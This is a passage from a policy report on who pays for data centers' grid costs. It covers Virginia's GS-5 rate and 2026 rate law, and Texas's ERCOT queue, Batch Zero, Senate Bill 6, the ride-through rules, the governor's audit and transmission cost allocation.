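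That margin is small, about $1.25 a month for a typical household when spread across Dominion's other customers. The study may also have left out a larger cost, fuel. It subtracts the cost of the gas plants, transmission and solar that Dominion would not have needed without data centers, but it does not list fuel, even though its starting revenue matches Dominion's full residential rate, which includes fuel. At the 2025 fuel charge, 1.6 GW of steady demand would use about $415 million of fuel a year, seven times the $59 million. If the study left that cost in its scenario without data centers, the saving could disappear.

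Even if the result is right, it describes a period when new plants were cheaper and capacity prices were low. E3's *Beyond the Headlines* (2026), which CloudHQ also sponsored, looks ahead by modeling large customers under GS-5. E3's *What Dominion’s Residential Rates Would Have Been Without Data Centers* (2026) reports the main result, which is that a large customer's payments exceed the cost of serving it in most scenarios. Whether they do in Virginia will depend on how much Dominion has to pay for new plants and how much of the regional cost the SCC assigns to GS-5.

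### Capacity and the 2026 rate law

GS-5's minimum generation charge excludes what Dominion pays for capacity in PJM's auction, so other customers may have to share the cost of capacity bought for a data center that uses much less than Dominion expected. If the data center uses everything it contracted for, the minimum charges have no effect, but its demand still helps push up the capacity price everyone pays.

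In early 2026, state legislators introduced a bill that would have required Dominion to propose charging GS-5 customers for certain capacity costs and for some of the distribution equipment that connects them, according to the Virginia State Corporation Commission (SCC)'s *Fiscal Impact Statement for Proposed Legislation* (2026). In a letter to the bill's sponsor, Senator Louise Lucas, the SCC's staff estimated that if the commission accepted the proposal, a typical household would save $5.52 a month in 2027 and GS-5 customers' bills would rise by 15.8% (Virginia State Corporation Commission, 2026).

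Governor Abigail Spanberger removed that requirement. The sponsors and Dominion complained that this would undermine her promise to make power affordable, while a commentary in The Enterprise argued that the changes would save households money. The final law instead gives the SCC a broad duty in Dominion's rate reviews. Under the Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to amend and reenact § 56-585.1:2* (2026), the commission must take "all measures to reasonably ensure" that other customers do not subsidize GS-5 customers and that GS-5 customers do not adversely affect those customers' rates.

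The second part of that duty could matter more than the first, because a data center can pay its full share and still raise other people's rates, as JLARC explained in its study. The SCC could still use the law to assign capacity costs to GS-5, because it kept those costs in the base rates it reviews every two years. But the law does not require it to, and the savings are uncertain. The duty also does not cover the yearly fuel factor, through which households pay for higher energy prices.

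The same law lets Dominion spend up to $900,000 a mile on burying local power lines. According to Inside Climate News' *Virginia Governor Signs Dominion-Backed Bills. All Eyes on Regulators Now*, that program already costs a typical household $4.88 a month. This is nearly as much as the capacity proposal would have saved.

### Who pays for new transmission lines

The SCC went further on transmission in an order on July 31, 2026, which requires Dominion to write a policy that makes large customers pay up front for the substations and lines that connect them directly to the grid. Google and Amazon had both asked for such payments to be voluntary, Utility Dive reported. The SCC's staff, the Piedmont Environmental Council and Old Dominion Electric Cooperative wanted a "but-for" test for assigning costs, according to a press roundup from the Governor of Virginia. Spanberger's administration took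 a similar position. Its deputy chief energy officer testified that a large customer should pay for any network upgrade that Dominion would not otherwise have needed.

The order leaves open who should pay for bigger lines that serve many customers, such as Valley Link, a planned 115-mile line that would carry more power toward Northern Virginia. The SCC said it could assign the cost of such a line to the GS-5 class in the future, according to States Newsroom's *SCC orders Dominion to develop tariff to assign more transmission costs* (2026). These costs are harder to assign because a large line may serve dozens of data centers as well as towns along the way, and no single customer made it necessary.

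GS-5 has already affected how Dominion divides these shared costs. Dominion wanted to recover about $1.5 billion for transmission, which would have added $2.90 a month to a typical household's bill. The SCC approved a revised formula that counts large customers as using at least 85% of their contracted demand, even when they use less, which reduced the increase to $0.94 a month.

### The electricity tax and the governor's energy plan

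Since July 2026, Virginia has also taxed data centers' electricity use at 1.1 cents per kWh. The tax runs for two years and applies even to power that a data center generates itself, according to the Virginia General Assembly's *Data Center Electricity Consumption Tax* (2026). A data center with a constant demand of 100 MW would pay about $9.6 million a year.

Up to $600 million a year from the tax goes to the state's general fund rather than directly to lowering electric bills, and data centers get back anything above that. They would reach the limit at about 55 TWh a year, compared with the nearly 34 TWh they used in 2023. Williams Mullen's *Virginia Budget Creates New Electricity Consumption Tax for Data Centers* (2026) explains that legislators also considered ending the sales tax exemption on data center equipment but kept it. The exemption saved the industry $928 million in fiscal year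 2023, so the new tax recovers only part of what the state gives up.

Spanberger's energy plan, released on October 1, 2026, calls for holding data centers responsible for the grid costs they add (Thrasher, 2026, *Virginia energy plan targets rising power demand, affordability and data-center costs*). The plan is a set of policy options and does not itself change any rates. It models five ways to supply the state, and the cheapest relies on small local power sources and on customers who can shift their use (Shah, 2026, *Data Centers Use 31% of Virginia’s Electricity*). Data centers could lower costs for everyone by cutting their demand at peak times, but GS-5 gives them little reason to, because a data center already below its minimum pays the same wires and generation charges even if it cuts further.

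The plan also forecasts that data centers will use more electricity than all of Virginia's households in the coming years. In *Governor Spanberger’s Energy Plan Highlights Need to Rein in Data Centers* (2026), the Chesapeake Bay Foundation praises the plan but points out that every scenario still relies heavily on fossil fuels. The foundation wants legislators to pass stricter rules for data centers in their 2027 session. The SCC will review how Dominion divides its costs that same year.

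## The ERCOT connection queue and the Texas pause on new data centers

Companies have requested far more power in Texas than in Virginia, and most of those projects will probably never open. *Texas, facing 438 GW queue, approves initial large-load interconnection process* (Walton, 2026) reports that ERCOT's connection queue held 438 GW of large loads in June 2026, almost 90% of it data centers. ERCOT defines a large load as a customer that wants at least 75 MW. By August the queue had reached 474 GW, and Governor Greg Abbott ordered ERCOT to stop connecting new data centers until it had audited them.

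### How much of the queue is real

The 474 GW queue is more than five times ERCOT's record peak demand of 91.1 GW. Energy Central's *ERCOT’s large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year* put the queue at 226 GW around the end of 2025, so it roughly doubled in seven or eight months. Between June and August it grew by 36 GW, equal to 40% of the record peak.

Only a small fraction of the proposed load has a live connection, according to Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test*. S&P Global expected data center demand in ERCOT to reach about 4 GW in 2026, less than 1% of the queue.

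Data centers account for about 427 GW of the queue, more than twice the 194 GW that BloombergNEF expects in the entire United States by 2035. Even if that forecast is far too low, the Texas projects cannot all go ahead.

ERCOT says its own recent forecasts are wrong too, because so many data centers have asked for connections prematurely. Cobler (2026) reported in *As data centers seek to tap Texas’ energy* that, taken at face value, these forecasts meant Texas had to more than quadruple its electricity production within six years. Four times ERCOT's 2025 use would be about 1,950 TWh, nearly half of what the whole country used that year.

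An inflated forecast does less direct harm to households in Texas than in Virginia, because Texas has no capacity auction where the forecast could raise prices. But ERCOT uses its forecast to plan for reliability, and investors need some idea of future demand before they build power plants.

Both ERCOT and data center companies say many projects in the queue lack financing or a tenant, according to ABC13 Houston's *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data centers* (2026). Others are probably duplicates. If a company wants one 500 MW data center and requests power at four possible sites, it adds 2,000 MW to the queue. Companies can also request more power for real projects than they will use, as Dominion has found in Virginia.

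ERCOT discounts the queue mainly by asking developers for proof that their projects are real. Developers submitted projects totaling about 205 GW for ERCOT's first group study, according to the law firm Bracewell (2026). ERCOT's *Batch Zero Verification and Audit PUCT Presentation* (2026) shows that much less is close to opening. In August, 17 large data centers and cryptocurrency mines, with an eventual peak demand of 6.6 GW, had cleared every step except ERCOT's final approval. Another 23 large loads, totaling 8.8 GW, could be ready to connect in the first half of 2027.

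| Group | Power |
|---|---|
| All large loads in the queue | 474 GW |
| Projects submitted for the first group study | about 205 GW |
| ERCOT's record peak, for comparison | 91.1 GW |
| Projects that could start connecting by mid-2027 | about 15.4 GW |
| Projects waiting only for final approval | 6.6 GW |

The 15.4 GW is about 3% of the 474 GW queue. It is a better guide to the next year than the full queue, but it isn't an estimate of how many projects will succeed, because more will follow after mid-2027. Even these projects will take time to reach full demand. ERCOT expects the 6.6 GW to build up over five years.

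### Batch Zero

ERCOT used to study each large project separately. That works when requests are rare, but with many projects in one area, each study depends on whether the other projects go ahead. For example, if a transmission line has room for 500 MW and three data centers each want 400 MW, ERCOT would find enough room for the first. The second would need a new line, and to study the third, ERCOT would have to assume that the second project and its line went ahead. If the second developer then dropped out, ERCOT would have to redo the third study. Jeff Billo of ERCOT told Cobler that the old process "really was not designed" for so many requests.

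Under the new method, ERCOT studies many projects together so it can see their combined effect and plan one set of upgrades. The first group is called Batch Zero. The PUC approved it on June 18, 2026, and experts told ABC13 Houston that no other US grid operator had tried anything like it.

Batch Zero sorts large loads into those that ERCOT treats as part of the expected system, called base loads, and those whose effects it still has to study. Projects that fit neither category have to wait for a later batch. Some base loads qualify because ERCOT had already included them in a stability assessment by May 1, or in a 2024 study of the Permian Basin, an oil region in West Texas. Others have to show that they are nearly ready to build. Depending on how a project qualifies, its developer may have to confirm that it has:

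- ordered equipment that takes 18 months or more to arrive
- signed binding contracts with a general contractor and a substation contractor
- obtained the necessary site approvals
- found a customer to use the data center
- provided financial security to the utility

The rules also require developers to show that they control the site and to disclose substantially similar requests elsewhere, which should expose some duplicates. Site control is a weak test, though, because an option to buy the land is enough. For most of the stronger tests, ERCOT initially accepted a developer's legal declaration without asking for the supporting purchase orders or contracts.

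Each developer has to submit a computer model of how its site will behave on the grid, and ERCOT found only about 18% of the first 290 models acceptable. A poor model doesn't prove that a project is speculative, since ERCOT says developers submitted their data in very different ways. Developers get 24 days to correct a model before ERCOT removes the project. ERCOT also received 41 requests for exceptions to the eligibility rules. It planned to reject 27, most of which lacked a qualifying connection study, and to consider 11.

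If the grid can't serve every project in full, ERCOT can offer part of the requested power now and more after transmission is added. Energy Central's *As data centers jostle to get on Texas' grid* gives the example of a developer that asks for 500 MW by 2028 and gets 100 MW at first. This could put existing lines to use much sooner than if every project waited for its full amount. But *The Texas Energy Reference Design*, from the Washington policy institute CSIS, warns that a partial offer may be too small to run even one building, which could leave an expensive site idle. Developers can also seek to connect projects as controllable loads, agreeing to let ERCOT adjust their demand.

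An offer becomes firm only after the developer signs a connection agreement and makes the required financial commitments, according to LLI Radar's *PGRR145 / NPRR1325 · the batch study process*, an unofficial tracker of the rules. ERCOT planned to make these offers in April 2027, but the governor's audit changed the schedule.

| Step | Plan in June 2026 | After the audit order |
|---|---|---|
| Developers apply | July 10 for base loads, July 24 for others | No change |
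| ERCOT classifies projects | August 7 | Provisional classification by August 31 |
| ERCOT reports on its checks of the projects | Checks to follow classification | December 10, 2026 |
| Study results and offers of power | April 9, 2027 | Later, with no new date in August |
| Work could begin on the next batch | June 2027 | Uncertain |

In November, BloombergNEF concluded that Batch Zero had "yet to produce evidence of positive impact." That was fair, but ERCOT hadn't completed a single group study, so it was too early to tell whether the method works. BloombergNEF thinks most policies for faster connections are still too new to evaluate. Batch Zero can be judged once developers receive their offers and have to decide whether to commit money to them.

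### Senate Bill 6

Senate Bill 6, which Texas enacted in 2025, gives the state much more control over large loads than PJM has over data centers in Virginia. It directs the PUC to set connection standards and lets ERCOT disconnect data centers in a grid emergency. Texas could authorize these cuts itself, but PJM needed FERC's approval for similar ones and didn't get it.

New large loads must prepare a plan for cutting their demand in an emergency, with 24 hours' notice, according to the consultancy Teneo's *How Data Centers are Remaking the U.S Electricity Sector* (2025). If a site's backup generators could cover more than half of its demand, it must also let ERCOT direct their use. The data center could then run for as long as its generators allowed, while the grid served homes with the power it had given up. Draft PUC rules would have required developers to disclose each site's fuel, how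 quickly its generators reach full output and any limit on their running hours.

The law also has rules for data centers that share a site and a meter with a power plant. When a data center takes the output of an existing plant, other customers can lose access to that power when they need it most. ERCOT therefore must study each proposal within 120 days, and the PUC then has 60 days to approve, change or reject it, according to the Texas Register (2026).

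The PUC decided its first such case in July 2026. Two data centers with a combined demand of about 525 MW would share a site with a 265.5 MW generator. The developer argued that the second data center should not face the same emergency cuts as the first, because together they would use more than the generator could produce. The PUC disagreed and required the second data center to be able to cut its entire demand within 30 minutes, Utility Dive reported. The PUC also barred the site from earning money for those cuts through certain demand response programs.

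The developer had a point, since the arrangement could take at most 265.5 MW of existing supply from other customers, and cutting 525 MW would more than replace it. But the rest of the data centers' demand would still come from the grid, and ERCOT would need to reduce that too in an emergency. White & Case's *PUCT affirms curtailment authority over co-located data centers* explains that the order settles for future cases that the size of the generator does not limit how much ERCOT can cut.

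### The September connection rules

In March 2026, the PUC proposed detailed connection standards to carry out Senate Bill 6. Mondaq's *Texas Senate Bill 6 Update* gives the main charges in the draft:

| Charge | Amount | For a 1 GW data center |
|---|---|---|
| Study fee | $100,000 up to 250 MW, $300,000 above that, plus any extra study costs | At least $300,000 |
| Financial security | $50,000 per MW | $50 million |
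| Non-refundable connection fee | $50,000 per MW | $50 million |

Developers would also help pay to build their connections. A data center would have to run at its contracted peak for five years to get back all of the remaining security, according to Mondaq's *Public Utility Commission of Texas Issues Proposed Rules for Large Load Interconnections*. A developer that overstated its needs could therefore have money tied up for a long time.

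The PUC gradually retreated from the non-refundable fee. It reduced such fees when it approved Batch Zero in June, according to *Texas approves plan to review first batch of data centers* (Webb, 2026). In the final standards, adopted on September 18, it dropped the connection fee and gave developers more time to meet the deadlines for starting to use power, according to *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection* (DiGangi, 2026).

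The softer rules are reasonable, partly because a developer that pays for its own connection and posts security has already covered much of the direct risk to its utility. Texas utilities in the competitive areas also don't build power plants for their customers, so they have less to lose than Dominion if a data center never opens. Dominion's new rate class requires $1.5 million of collateral per MW, 30 times the security in the Texas draft, but that collateral also protects against the cost of unused power plants. Longer deadlines also make sense because a serious project can fall behind for reasons outside its control, such as a late transformer.

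The case against dropping the fee is that refundable money does much less to discourage duplicate requests. If borrowing costs 6% a year, a refundable deposit of $50 million costs the developer $3 million a year. A non-refundable fee would cost the full $50 million at every site where the developer signed an agreement. That fee would add less than 0.2% to the cost of a real 1 GW data center, which the Maryland Office of People's Counsel put at about $30 billion, so few serious projects would fail over it. Longer deadlines can also let a stalled project hold capacity that another could use.

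The PUC probably gave up a useful way to filter the queue. Ohio Power's experience suggests that financial commitments shrink a queue, although its terms included years of minimum payments, a much bigger commitment than a one-time fee. The fee might also have come too late to shorten the queue quickly, because developers would have owed it only after ERCOT finished studying their projects.

### Keeping data centers connected during a voltage dip

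A data center can threaten the grid by suddenly using less power as well as by using too much. Lightning or a damaged line can make the voltage dip briefly across a wide area. Most equipment keeps running, but data centers often switch to batteries or backup generators to protect their computers. If several switch at once, the grid loses a large amount of demand within a fraction of a second.

Power plants can't reduce their output that quickly. If five data centers near one another each draw 400 MW and all disconnect, the grid has 2,000 MW more supply than demand, which pushes up its voltage and frequency (the rate at which the current alternates). Power plants and other equipment may then disconnect to avoid damage, which can turn the surplus into a shortage. In *New Ride-through Requirements for Large Computational Facilities* (2026), ERCOT explains that a routine disturbance could grow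 into wider outages this way.

ERCOT's *PUCT Report* (2026) records many events since October 2022 in which large computing sites dropped off the grid during an ordinary voltage disturbance, even though its protective equipment had worked as intended. None of these events caused the kind of cascade ERCOT fears, but future events will be larger as more data centers connect.

On July 9, 2026, the PUC approved rules that require new data centers and cryptocurrency mines to "ride through" such disturbances. They took effect on August 1. The lower the voltage falls, the less time a site has to stay connected:

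| Voltage compared with normal | Minimum time connected |
|---|---|
| Above 120% | No requirement |
| Above 110%, up to 120% | 1 second |
| 90% to 110% | Continuously |
| 80% to just under 90% | 2 seconds |
| 50% to just under 80% | 0.5 seconds |
| 35% to just under 50% | 0.25 seconds |
| Below 35% | 0.15 seconds |

These times are short because the grid usually isolates a fault in a fraction of a second. A site also has to keep drawing power through a mild voltage dip, although it can reduce its demand in proportion to the voltage. During a deeper dip it can reduce demand further, but it has to return to at least 90% of its earlier demand within two seconds after the voltage recovers. Without that requirement, a data center could count as connected while running entirely on its batteries.

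The grid normally runs at 60 hertz, or cycles per second. Data centers must stay connected for as long as the frequency is between 58.8 and 61.2 hertz, and for nearly five minutes if it falls as low as 57.5 or rises as high as 63. Exceptions apply to sites that have agreed to cut demand when the frequency falls, since that helps the grid.

A site that fails has 90 days to report the cause, another 90 to propose a solution and 180 more to carry it out. A fix could therefore take almost a year, or longer with ERCOT's permission. If the site poses an imminent risk, ERCOT can disconnect it until the owner shows that it can comply.

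The biggest gap in the new rules is the exemption for older sites. Data centers that were running or had permission to connect by November 14, 2025, are exempt, as are some that had signed agreements and met other conditions by then. They lose the exemption if they later make a large enough change. These sites are the most likely to have caused the events that ERCOT recorded. ERCOT can ask them to use less power at times, but the new rules mostly keep the problem from growing rather than fix it at existing sites.

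The industry objected to both the cost and the legal basis. Goostree, a representative of affected companies, said that members would pay $500,000 to $1 million per MW, according to E&E News' *Texas approves grid standards to keep data centers online*. At $30 billion per gigawatt, that would add about 2% to 3% to the cost of a new data center. This is unlikely to stop many AI projects, but it could matter more to cryptocurrency miners, whose buildings and equipment can be much cheaper.

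The Data Center Coalition wanted looser technical limits and a later cutoff for exemptions, and Google supported its proposal. ERCOT made some changes but kept the November 2025 cutoff. Industrial customers and the Texas Blockchain Council argued that ERCOT has no authority to set such requirements for retail customers. TIEC, an industrial group, proposed replacing "requirements" with "guidance," which would have left ERCOT with little to enforce.

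Only the industrial gas producer Air Liquide and CMC Steel voted against the rules in the main industry committee. Neither explained its vote, but both may have been thinking of their own plants, since ERCOT plans similar rules for other kinds of large loads. PUC staff thought the underlying danger was beyond dispute (DiGangi, 2026, *Texas PUC approves ‘ride-through’ rules for data centers*). A court could still decide that ERCOT lacks the authority to address it through these rules.

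### The governor's audit and the pause

In a letter dated August 3, less than a month after the PUC approved the ride-through rules, Abbott (2026) ordered the heads of the PUC and ERCOT to verify and audit all data centers in the connection process before letting any more proceed. Any project that failed to comply would lose its chance to connect.

Abbott gave three reasons. The 474 GW of requests could endanger the grid, some data centers had not complied with a state survey of their water and power use, and recent hearings had raised concerns about their effect on local communities. Each project therefore has to report:

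- the tax breaks and other public money it expects
- its electricity use and any power it will generate itself
- its water use, water sources and cooling technology
- how it will limit noise, light, traffic and other effects on neighbors
- who owns and controls it

ERCOT carried out the order more narrowly than its wording suggested. It limited the main checks to Batch Zero, which has about 250 to 300 projects totaling roughly 200 GW of demand. A handful are factories or other industrial sites. The pause applies only to data centers and cryptocurrency mines of at least 75 MW that still need approval to start drawing power. Sites between 25 and 75 MW can still connect, but they must answer the questions about community effects. In April there were 157 of these smaller projects, totaling 8.8 GW, more than the 6.6 GW of large projects the pause was holding back at the last step.

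The reliability argument for the pause is weak. The 17 projects it stopped at the last step had already passed ERCOT's other checks and together made up 1.4% of the queue. Almost none of the remaining 467 GW could have connected in the next few months anyway. If the grid cannot handle so many data centers, ERCOT needs to finish the group study that would show where the limits are, but the audit delayed that study.

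The audit is more useful. ERCOT had intended to verify the projects in Batch Zero, but only after telling developers how it had classified them. Gibson Dunn's *What Governor Abbott’s Data Center Audit Directive Means for ERCOT* explains that the order moved this verification to the start of the process. ERCOT now plans to check developers' declarations against evidence such as purchase orders and contracts, and to inspect some sites that are due to connect soon. A large project that fails the checks or doesn't respond loses its place in Batch Zero. Removing such projects before the study would leave more room for the others and spare ERCOT from planning lines for data centers that nobody will build.

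Regulators have less power to make developers answer the questions about water, noise and tax breaks. At a legislative hearing on August 19, they conceded that they have no explicit authority over these matters and would rely on voluntary statements from developers (Holland & Knight, 2026). ERCOT will name the developers that don't answer, but only in a confidential version of its report. The information could still help legislators. One senior member of the committee said he planned a bill to repeal the sales tax exemption for data centers.

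Data center companies mostly welcomed the audit in public, and at least 43 had endorsed Abbott's approach by mid-August. This support doesn't show that the pause was harmless. Companies with strong projects could benefit if the audit removed weaker competitors, and they had little to gain from criticizing a governor who could influence whether they connected to the grid.

BloombergNEF was more critical, warning that the pause could delay 49.8 GW of data centers, nearly 20% of all those in development in the United States, according to POWER Magazine's *Batch Zero*. *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load* (Patel, 2026) reported that BloombergNEF put the possible cost to projects at up to $15 billion. That would be about $300 million per gigawatt, or 1% of the typical construction cost. The 49.8 GW is only about 12% of the data center capacity that developers have requested in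 Texas, which shows how heavily BloombergNEF discounts the queue there. Most of the 49.8 GW would not have opened in 2026 even without the pause.

The projects closest to opening were delayed by at least four months. Inside Climate News' *ERCOT Says Abbott's Data Center Audit Will Be Done in December* pointed out that no large data center would connect until after the November elections. This was convenient for Abbott, who was running for reelection amid a public backlash against data centers. But ERCOT also needed time to survey more than 400 data centers, which it planned to do by September according to Weber's (2026) *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers*, and to let developers correct mistakes.

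ERCOT is due to file two reports on December 10, 2026, one on whether projects qualify for Batch Zero and the other on how they affect communities. The PUC is scheduled to meet on December 17. The pause lasts until ERCOT finishes checking eligibility, so the 17 waiting projects could start connecting soon afterward if they pass.

Other projects will have to wait much longer. In mid-August ERCOT still hoped to finish the Batch Zero study by April 2027, but on August 20 its general counsel, Chad Seely, told the PUC ERCOT would miss that deadline, Utility Dive reported. The delay also holds up ERCOT's next long-term forecast, which it wants to base partly on projects that have passed the audit. The rules could change again in the meantime. The legislature meets in January 2027, and the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke expects the PUC to ask lawmakers for more authority over data centers.

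## Who pays for new transmission lines in Texas

Every customer on the ERCOT grid helps pay for its transmission lines. A large customer's share depends on its demand in four 15-minute periods each summer, so a data center can avoid most of the cost by using less power during those periods, which leaves other customers paying more. Senate Bill 6 ordered the PUC to review this method and change its rules by December 31, 2026. The outcome matters more now because Texas is planning high-voltage lines that could cost about $33 billion.

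### How four summer peaks divide the cost

Transmission cost ERCOT's customers about $5.4 billion in 2025, according to NRG (2025), which owns both electricity retailers and power plants in Texas. The state divides that cost by a method called four coincident peak (4CP), based on the 15 minutes of highest demand on the whole grid in each of June, July, August and September.

Each wires company, city-owned utility and cooperative owes a share of the $5.4 billion equal to its share of demand in those four periods. The regulated wires companies then use the same four periods to divide their part among groups of customers, such as households and large industry. They also bill each large business by its own demand in those periods. Households pay for each kilowatt-hour, no matter when they use it.

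The statewide rate in 2025 was $68.55 a year for each kilowatt of demand at the four peaks. Suppose two data centers each draw 100 MW all year. The first runs straight through the peaks, while the second cuts its demand to 20 MW by pausing work or starting its backup generators:

First: 100,000 kW × $68.55 = $6.86 million a year
Second: 20,000 kW × $68.55 = $1.37 million a year

The second data center saves about $5.5 million by cutting its use by 80 MWh, which is less than it normally uses in an hour. The exact saving depends on the local wires company's rate, and would be between $3.3 million and $6.8 million across the range of rates that NRG gives.

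In practice the second data center has to cut its demand more often, because nobody knows until the month is over which 15 minutes counted. If it cut 80 MW for three hours on 30 hot afternoons, it would give up 7,200 MWh and save about $760 per MWh, many times the usual wholesale price of power.

The lines cost the same whether or not the second data center cuts its demand, so other customers pay nearly all of the $5.5 million. That cost is spread across the whole grid, where the four peaks average about 79 GW, so removing 80 MW raises everyone's rate by only 0.1%. REPAIR's *Comments of Retail Electric Providers for Affordable, Innovative Rates*, a filing by Base Power, Octopus Energy and Tesla's retail company, implies that a typical household pays about $247 a year for transmission, so its bill would rise by 25 cents a year. If 50 data centers of the same size cut their demand this way,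 the household would pay about $13 more a year.

Costs can also shift even when nobody avoids a peak, because the wires companies usually update each customer group's share only about every four years. Suppose a company's customers have 100 units of demand at the peaks, 50 from households, and each unit costs $1. If new data centers add 20 units, the company owes $120. Households should still pay $50, but if their share stays at 50% until the next update, they pay $60.

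Texas households used 34.5% of the state's electricity in 2024 and paid about 46% of transmission costs. The difference doesn't by itself show that they pay too much, because households use a lot of air conditioning on summer afternoons, and any method based on summer peaks will assign them more than their share of yearly use. In the Houston area, though, the gap grew from 12.6 percentage points in 2018 to 16 in 2023. REPAIR attributes this growth to large customers cutting their demand at the peaks. If that is right, the change costs a household about $18 a year.

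### The review that Senate Bill 6 ordered

K&L Gates' *Request for Comments on Texas PUCT Draft Report Regarding Transmission Cost Recovery* (2026) summarizes a March 2026 draft report in which PUC staff found several faults with 4CP. The method leaves out winter, when power can also run short, and rewards customers for cutting demand at the wrong time of day. ERCOT's record peak in July came at 6 p.m., when solar panels were still producing, but supply is usually tightest later in the evening, as solar output fades. A data center could cut its demand at 6 p.m., return to full power at 8 p.m. and still save millions of dollars.

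Staff also concluded that a customer that uses no power at the four statewide peaks probably still needs major transmission upgrades, because the grid has to serve it for the rest of the year. Wires companies plan their lines around local peaks, which often come at different times from the statewide ones. A data center could reduce the need for new lines if it cut its demand whenever nearby lines were full.

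The draft report listed six possible changes:

| Option | What it would do |
|---|---|
| Count more than four peaks | Make avoidance harder and possibly include winter |
| Measure each peak over more than 15 minutes | Make customers cut for longer to save money |
| End allowances for connection costs | Make large loads pay the full cost of their own connections |
| Charge for wider upgrades | Make large loads pay part of the cost of lines that others also use |
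| Update each group's share every year | Stop households from paying on outdated shares |
| Set a minimum demand charge for 10 to 15 years | Bill large loads on contracted demand, even if they cut their use at the peaks |

Counting more peaks would help households less than the debate suggests. REPAIR used the staff's figures to estimate that counting one peak each month would lower the household share from about 46% to 43% and save each household $16.73 a year. Counting six peaks would raise a household's cost by $4.82. This may be because a few extra peaks could fall on very cold mornings, when homes with electric heating use a lot of power.

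The environmental group Sierra Club (2026) prefers to combine total energy use with peak demand in all 12 months. If each counted for half, the household share would fall to about 39%, and a household would save roughly $40 a year. A data center could avoid the energy part only by using less power all year. The drawback is that companies build lines for the highest flow they expect, so a factory that runs steadily would pay more even if it had done little to cause the peak.

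REPAIR's members want retailers to be able to choose the same peak-based billing as large businesses. A large customer that cuts 1 MW at the peaks saves $68,550 a year, while a retailer whose household customers do the same saves $94. City-owned utilities and cooperatives already pay by peak demand, and 44.6% of their household customers take part in programs that reduce use at certain times, compared with 10.1% in areas with competing retailers.

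The proposal would give more households a reason to use smart thermostats and batteries, but the claimed saving of more than $250 a year is about all that a household now pays for transmission. Not every household could save that much, because customers would still have to cover the same $5.4 billion. REPAIR members Tesla and Base Power also have a commercial interest in the proposal, since they supply home batteries.

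Industrial users and flexible data centers would lose the most if the 4CP incentive ended. ERCOT counted 1,080 large customers responding to 4CP in 2024, up from 418 in 2022, according to NRG. The best argument for keeping the incentive is that these customers reduce demand on hot afternoons. Staff accept that 4CP caused fewer problems when energy prices were also high during those hours. NRG wants to replace 4CP, but it has a financial interest in the change because its power plants could earn more if large customers stopped cutting demand.

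Texas could keep the useful part of these cuts by paying large loads to reduce their use when the grid is strained. Sierra Club lists a separate PUC project to do this. The payments would reward cuts during a shortage at 8 p.m. or on a freezing morning, without changing who pays for the lines.

### The July 2026 proposal

In May, the PUC's staff presented a plan to protect households and small businesses, according to E&E News' *Texas regulators pitch grid cost revamp for data centers*. The plan combined a minimum charge for certain large users with a weaker incentive to avoid using power at peak times. The PUC published its formal proposal on July 24.

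Under the proposal described in *Who Pays for the High-Powered Grid that Data Centers Need?* (Masum, 2026), a new large-load customer would contract with its utility for a set amount of power, which would determine its minimum bill. Billing would start when the power was available, even if the data center had not opened, and would continue for at least 20 years, compared with 10 to 15 years in the staff's draft and 14 years under Virginia's GS-5 rate.

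If the minimum charge were based on 100% of contracted demand, both data centers in the earlier example would pay $6.86 million a year, and the second would gain nothing by cutting its use at the peaks. Existing factories would not owe this minimum, so it matters more to new data centers, while factories are more affected by the number of peaks.

A developer would also have to put down money before ERCOT finished studying its project. If the developer dropped out, the utility would first deduct its own costs. The developer would get back a fifth of the rest, and the remainder would help lower transmission rates. For example, a developer that had posted $50 million and cost its utility $10 million would get back $8 million. By contrast, the PUC eased its separate connection rules in September by dropping the non-refundable fee.

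The proposal makes a data center pay for the lines and substation that connect it to the grid, but it leaves open who pays for larger upgrades farther away. Governor Abbott had told the PUC and ERCOT on June 10 to protect households from data center costs, and Masum notes that Abbott wanted data centers to fund all the infrastructure needed to serve them. PUC staff found the idea attractive but hard to carry out. For example, if ERCOT studies ten data centers together and finds they need a new line that would also serve a nearby town, there is no obvious way to divide the cost.

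Sierra Club (2026) supported the minimum charge and the new way of dividing costs but asked for more protection for households. Some consumer advocates had complained in June that the PUC was taking too long, according to The Highlander's *State law may be key to halt transmission line* (2026). The PUC was still within the legal deadline, but the delay meant it was considering expensive new lines before deciding who would pay for them.

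BTW Media reported that the PUC expected to finish the rules by December 2026. The PUC meets on December 17, two weeks before the deadline. The most important details in the final rules will be how much of a data center's contracted demand the minimum covers and whether any data centers are exempt.

### The 765-kilovolt lines

A 765-kilovolt line carries much more power than the state's existing lines, so Texas needs fewer routes. The plan for these lines began with the Permian Basin in West Texas. A 2023 law required a plan for reliable power there, according to an order by the Public Utility Commission of Texas (PUC). In 2025 the PUC chose 765 kilovolts over a lower voltage to meet the region's fast-growing needs, as RTO Insider's *Texas PUC Approves 765-kV Transmission Option for Permian Basin* (2025) reported. The wider plan extends the high-voltage network across the state.

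Data centers are only part of the reason for the lines, since legislators ordered the Permian part of the plan before most of today's queue existed. NRG argues that large loads running day and night justify both the Permian plan and the statewide network. But that description fits oil and gas equipment as well as data centers, and NRG doesn't divide the need between them.

The lines have run into strong opposition in rural areas. In June, the PUC voted 5-0 to pause its review of the first of five lines (Webb, 2026, *Texas slows electric transmission review process*). Landowners along one $2 billion line said nobody had properly told them about changes to its route (Wilden, 2026, *Texas landowners seek pause in $2B, 765-kV transmission line case*). On August 28, after hours of testimony, the PUC approved two lines to West Texas (Nogueras Ramos, 2026, *PUC approves two statewide transmission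 lines*). Opponents of renewable energy and many state politicians had also fought the lines, while grid managers said Texas needed more transmission (Buchele, 2026, *Despite protest, regulators clear path for bigger transmission lines across Texas*).

NRG cites an ERCOT estimate of $30.75 billion to $32.99 billion for the Permian plan, the statewide network and associated projects. The Highlander puts the 765-kilovolt projects at $33 billion, or close to $80 billion with financing, maintenance and profits over the life of the lines. Neither estimate includes $14.9 billion of other transmission projects that, in early 2025, companies were building or had approval to build but customers were not yet paying for.

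NRG expects the $30 billion to $33 billion of spending to add more than $5 billion a year to transmission costs, nearly doubling them. That looks somewhat high. NRG says it assumed a 7% cost of capital, a 30-year life and yearly operating costs of 2%. For $33 billion of lines, the first year would then cost:

Return: $33 billion × 0.07 = $2.31 billion
Depreciation: $33 billion ÷ 30 = $1.10 billion
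Operation: $33 billion × 0.02 = $0.66 billion
Total: $4.07 billion

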